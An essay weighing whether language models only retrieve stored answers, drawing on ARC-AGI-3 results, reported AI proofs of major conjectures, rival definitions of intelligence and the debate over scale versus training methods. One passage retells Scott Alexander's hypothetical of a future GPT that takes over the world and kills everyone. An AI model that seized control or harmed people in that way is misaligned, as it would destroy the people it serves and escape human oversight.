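In spring, the models often misread the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and lists the common failures. In one, a model correctly identified what an action did nearby but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Language models' low ARC-AGI-3 scores in early 2026 did not prove that the models only look things up, because the scores partly reflected how little the models could remember during a task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories instead of losing them, without changing the model itself. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, which makes comparisons between companies fairer but makes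 it harder for the model to build on earlier work.

Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They report scores of about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, again without changing the models. However, the scores are for the public games, they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. The designers had also told the models how to approach an unknown game, and working that out is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

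GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain as stored answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The best run in the standard set-up cost about $26,000, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. In the standard set-up, more reasoning made the test cheaper. At medium effort, the run cost $48,000 because the model needed more actions, and it scored only 38.6%.

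The contest for offline systems has the same game format but much less computing power. Faisal gives the winning score as 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, used one graphics processor for nine hours. The system doesn't train its parameters on the test games. Instead, it keeps what it learns in files, which list the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out, and it reads them later. The model itself has to select what to record.

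### Problems without a stored answer

A model can't have stored the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

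A month earlier, OpenAI released its AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has long worked on the conjecture, credited the proof with a completely new construction.

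The third example involves ordinary research rather than famous problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined calculations in theoretical physics whose solutions had never appeared in print. A typical one would take an expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. A system that had copied those solutions would have repeated the errors.

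### Which lookup claims survive

Language models do more than return stored answers. Whatever measure of similarity it uses, a nearest-neighbour method that stores whole solutions can only return one of them or an average of several, so it can't return a proof that isn't in the store.

A second claim is that models succeed only on cases close to their training data by a fixed, simple measure, such as shared words or matching grid cells. Results on the hidden ARC puzzles and games are strong evidence against this, because problems that look alike can have different rules. The chess results show that the claim was still partly true of models from 2025 and early 2026 when they had to answer without reasoning.

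Lookup could still supply the parts of a solution. Kamb and Ganguli's image networks produced new pictures from stored patches, and a model might likewise build a new proof from familiar steps. But their networks also produced trousers with three legs, and one such mistake would make a proof fail. If a proof has 1,000 steps and stored examples narrow each step to two choices, there are still about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences, far too many to try. Splitting the proof into smaller results and checking each one separately reduces the search enormously, but then the model, or a person working with it, has to choose smaller results that help prove the full one.

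None of these results excludes the remaining claim, that a model retrieves familiar steps using a learned measure of similarity, then combines and checks them. But in this version, as with parity, most of what the system has learned is in the measure of similarity, which determines which steps count as relevant to a problem that nobody has solved.

None of the results measures how efficiently a system learns, which Chollet considers the mark of intelligence. Measuring this would require counting the experience that went into a skill, and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how much training the model needed. The published successes also don't show how many other problems the same models failed to solve.

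ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because it counts actions. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes, praised how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learns to solve new environments. But the count starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model or a human player learned beforehand.

To find out how far a network can get without that preparation, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, of which there are only about a thousand. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. A better method might get more out of the same puzzles, but the gap between 7% and the contest winner's 91.25% suggests that much of the best systems' skill comes from knowledge that they or their designers had before the test.

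## What counts as a step toward general intelligence

The definition of intelligence determines whether knowledge that a system had before a test should count against it, so better tests can't settle that question. Chollet contrasts two old definitions of artificial intelligence. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined it as machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A definition paraphrased from John McCarthy describes it as machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. A large enough lookup table could meet Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's. Most later definitions develop one of these two ideas, or add a condition about how the machine works.

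### What a system can do

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later wrote *Learning Curve Theory*, boiled about 70 published definitions down to one. Intelligence, they concluded, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. One with a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. The formula has no term for how the agent chooses its actions or how much training it needed.

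Nobody can compute this sum, so practical definitions use levels of skill. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. In between, a "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult. The paper grades breadth separately, so Deep Blue ranks very high but only as a narrow system. To count as general, a system must also be able to learn new skills. Other definitions require a system to do a large share of economically useful human work.

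The best argument for counting only performance is that a system's effects on the world depend on what it can do. Scott Alexander made this argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten before GPT-4 came out, using a story in which a future GPT takes over the world and kills everyone. Alien archaeologists later conclude that it only matched patterns in what Caesar and Alexander the Great had done, and never showed true intelligence. Scott Alexander's response is roughly that this distinction wouldn't matter.

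That is a good reason to care about performance, whatever one calls it, but performance is hard to measure. Legg and Hutter's sum covers infinitely many environments, and any real test can include only a small sample of them, which developers can prepare for.

### How little a system needs in order to learn

Chollet measures the learner instead of the skill it ends up with. In his formula, intelligence over a chosen range of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of

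ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | The value the tester places on solving it |
| C and p(C) | A course of training that brings the learner to that level, and its probability |
| G | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution still missing from the simplest program that gets the training cases right, even with the help of the learner's starting knowledge |
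| P | Priors: the share of the solution that the learner starts with |
| E | Experience: the relevant information that training offers and the learner doesn't yet have, added up over every step, as a share of the solution |

The "solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill on new cases. G, P and E are all measured relative to its length in bits. The sum includes only successful training, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses half its score.

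Suppose the solution to a task is 100 bits long, and ω and θ are both 1. Two learners, A and B, each start with 10 of the bits, so P = 0.1. The training examples supply another 50. The remaining 40 bits are in neither the learners' starting knowledge nor the examples, so G = 0.4.

Program A learns everything in one pass through the examples. Its experience is 50 bits, or E = 0.5, so its score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Program B needs ten passes through the same examples and retains nothing until the last one. Each pass contains the same 50 bits, so E = 5 and its score is 0.4 / 5.1, or about 0.078. Both end up equally skilled, but A scores 8.5 times as high. A third program, whose designer wrote in the whole solution, has P = 1 and G = 0, so it scores zero however well it performs.

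The logician Yuri Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but not the mathematics. He points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose G is 1/100 in one language, because 1 bit out of 100 is missing, and each of these lengths is a million bits greater in a second language. In the second language, G for the same task is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1 and at the other end of the scale.

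Changing the language raises learner A's score to about 16,700 and learner B's to about 1,960. Their ratio is still 8.5, because the extra million bits cancel out of P and E and affect G equally for both. Gurevich's objection therefore doesn't undermine this kind of comparison. It is more serious when the formula averages over tasks, because a task with 1 bit missing and a task with 90 bits missing now count as almost equally difficult.

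Gurevich also notes that no program can calculate these lengths, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real phenomenon the model corresponds to. Chollet presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. The formula seems to work best as such a guide, giving researchers a reason to count examples or actions when comparing systems, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

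### How a system gets its answers

Some critics would not call certain mechanisms intelligent, whatever they achieved. Block's psychologism is the philosophical form of this position. A recent version is a reply to a 2026 essay in *Nature*, in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond that such claims confuse "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" with intelligence.

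Their main argument is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and human evaluators often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

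The raters in the second example did work differently, but the difference also shows up in behaviour. A test with enough uncertain cases would detect it without anyone looking inside the model. Much of the reply's other evidence also concerns performance, such as instability on slightly altered medical tests and small economic gains from AI.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the standard that current systems fail to meet. That definition does not depend on how a system works. Under it, the mechanism matters only as evidence of how the system would perform in untested environments, and better results can outweigh that evidence. To exclude a mechanism regardless of its results, they would need a different definition, closer to Block's, and an account of which mechanisms qualify.

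Part of their case is also out of date. They say AI solved some of Paul Erdős's open problems by rapidly recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems were merely obscure. But the Riemann hypothesis was not obscure, and the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a new construction.

### The same three systems under each definition

| | Performance | Efficiency | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
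| Exact table with an entry for every case | As intelligent as an agent that acts the same way | Zero | Not intelligent |
| Nearest-neighbour learner | More intelligent as more cases widen what it can do | Low, and no higher with more cases | Not intelligent |
| Current language model | Highly intelligent | Depends on where the learner's history begins | Disputed |

The definitions disagree most about the exact table. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a table with a good action for every situation would get full marks. Under Chollet's, a table that starts out complete has nothing left to learn, and one that must be filled in from experience never reaches the required skill on new cases, so its training doesn't count. A full table for conversation can't fit in the universe, so people who judge real systems by performance will never have to accept one as intelligent.

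A nearest-neighbour learner does better under Chollet's formula than one might expect. One of his examples has two training points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is to answer "true" for any number above zero. That rule mislabels a third point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A nearest-neighbour program labels it correctly because it is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Storing old cases takes more space than storing the short rule, but it can prepare a program better for new cases.

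Adding cases raises this program's skill, which is progress under the performance definition if the new cases cover new tasks. It isn't progress under Chollet's definition, because the program is no better at turning cases into skill than it was before. This disagreement is behind the argument about scale. Someone who says that a bigger store of cases is no step toward general intelligence has already rejected the performance definition.

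A language model's learning efficiency depends on whether we measure the training procedure or the finished model. The training procedure starts from random parameters and uses an enormous amount of experience. The finished model has little experience of a new game, but everything relevant that it learned in training counts as priors. Knowledge unrelated to the game barely lowers its score under Chollet's formula. A model that learns new tasks faster after more training has therefore become a more efficient learner in the second sense. A nearest-neighbour method with a fixed distance never improves in this way.

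### The case for scale

GPT-3 was an early sign that language models could improve in this way. OpenAI announced it in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, it could often do the task without further training. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, takes this as evidence for what it calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all their data. Under the weak version, which the essay attributes to DeepMind at the time, general intelligence will also need enormous computing power, but people must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

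Gwern explains why more data might move a network from lookup to rules. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorizing takes less space when the network has seen only a few sums. The internet contains far too many sums to store, so with enough data the general method takes less space. Chollet's hash table can't make this switch because it can't represent a method of addition.

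The essay also argues that the last small improvements in prediction matter most. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that picks between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit of error over 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story reduces the error by even less on average. By Gwern's estimate, people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and the models of 2020 were more than 0.4 bits worse, a gap that included everything those models couldn't yet understand.

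Gwern had long found this reasoning logically sound but unconvincing, because training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 largely removed Gwern's doubts, though he still admitted that nobody could say which abilities lowering the loss further would bring.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton uses the history of AI to argue for scale. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in human knowledge, but general methods that could use more computing eventually beat them. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. His lesson is about which methods to choose, so it allows for inventing new ones. It is also about performance, and Deep Blue's search, which fits the lesson perfectly, improved performance at chess without bringing generality.

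Gary Marcus draws the opposite conclusion in *Breaking news*. He accepts that current models "aren't literally look up tables", but says they have considerable trouble outside the space around their training examples. He argues that because unusual cases never run out, there will never be enough data, and AGI will need other approaches. He cites a 2024 preprint by Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues, who studied models that connect images with text and found that steady gains in performance on a concept required exponentially more training data. For instance, if ten times as many pictures of an animal add ten percentage points of accuracy, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as many.

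This finding is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to cover every rare case with examples. But scaling laws with small exponents also describe very slow improvement, so it doesn't surprise people who expect scaling to work. It shows how many resources progress requires under one method, not that progress stops. It also concerns recognizing things in pictures, where examples of each thing matter a great deal, so it is weak evidence about problems that a model can solve by working through steps.

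Marcus had earlier used GPT-2's mistakes as evidence that purely statistical AI was a dead end. Alexander replied that GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters and made fewer mistakes, so failures at one size don't show how a larger model will do. Alexander also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. Presumably the child was not missing a component of reasoning that adults have. Alexander was close to 50–50 on whether scale would be enough, and gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another major change of approach.

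### Scale and method changed together

Language models have improved enormously since then, but their improvement is a poor test of the scaling hypothesis because developers also changed their methods. The most important change was in reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a network to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Models trained on hard problems learn to write long chains of intermediate steps, check them, and start again when something goes wrong. A longer chain also lets the same network use more computation for each answer.

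Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show some of this separately. Jared Kaplan, who had worked with Sharma on the geometric theory of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the numbers behind the charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and the losses are comparable only within one company.

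| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the table's closest test of scale, since it was a larger model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, so scale helped, but less than the change in training did.

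The history of OpenAI's pretraining fits this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability scores began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when these methods arrived. The forum writer nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025. That would make sense if Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later, though the data are sparse.

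Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This isn't a clean test of scale, because research may also have contributed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a lot of unused computing power at once.

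Researchers usually estimate how much the methods themselves have improved by measuring how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same result. Their estimates vary widely. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a factor of about 3 a year for pretraining. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put it at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. MIRI's own figure for matching an existing capability, with later training included, is 16 to 60. After three years, the same result would take 1/27 of the original computing at a factor of 3, 1/216 at 6, and 1/216,000 at 60.

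Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at release. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

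Some of the improvement comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public data sets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by 3.7. A better selection of cases would also help a nearest-neighbour method, so this part of the progress is the weakest evidence on whether networks have moved beyond lookup. But the largest of these models used only 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for larger models.

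There may be no single correct way to divide credit for progress between scale and design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over the older type of network it replaced grows with scale. Suppose an old design scores 50 when small and 60 when large, and a new design scores 52 and 75. Going from the small old model to the large new one gains 25 points. If developers enlarge the old design and then switch, scale gets credit for 10 of those points and the design for 15. If they switch first, the design gets 2 points and scale gets 23.

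In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the newer methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, which means training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This could be true even though o3 beat GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes achieves already. If so, scale made the later methods possible but was not enough by itself. The record since 2020 supports that claim better than the strong scaling hypothesis. It also counts against Marcus's expectation that progress would require abandoning these networks, since the new methods use the same basic kind of network.

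### How much data people need

People learn from far less text than large language models do. A generous upper limit for a person is 200 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 20 years, which comes to about 1.4 billion words, or 1.9 billion tokens at four tokens for every three words. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 8,000 times as many. Patel and Han write that the largest current models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many as a person takes in.

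Comparing how much text a language model and a 20-year-old have learned from leaves out what the person has seen, heard and done, which is much more information than the words they have read. It also doesn't account for breadth, since no 20-year-old knows as many languages and subjects as a language model. A model that had to learn only what one person knows might need less text, though probably not 100,000 times less.

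Evolution may also explain the difference, because people don't start from random parameters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it holds less than a gigabyte. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only information that stays useful over very long periods, such as the idea that the world consists of objects. Genes therefore can't hold anything like a library of stored cases, though they may provide a very good way of learning.

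In Chollet's scheme, inherited knowledge counts as priors and lowers the score, while an inherited learning strategy counts as intelligence. He admits that the line between them is subjective. The same problem arises with language models, because pretraining gives them both facts and ways of learning from a prompt. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester, so it looks very efficient if its learning strategies count as intelligence, but it is thousands of times less efficient than the testers if all the text behind those strategies counts as experience.
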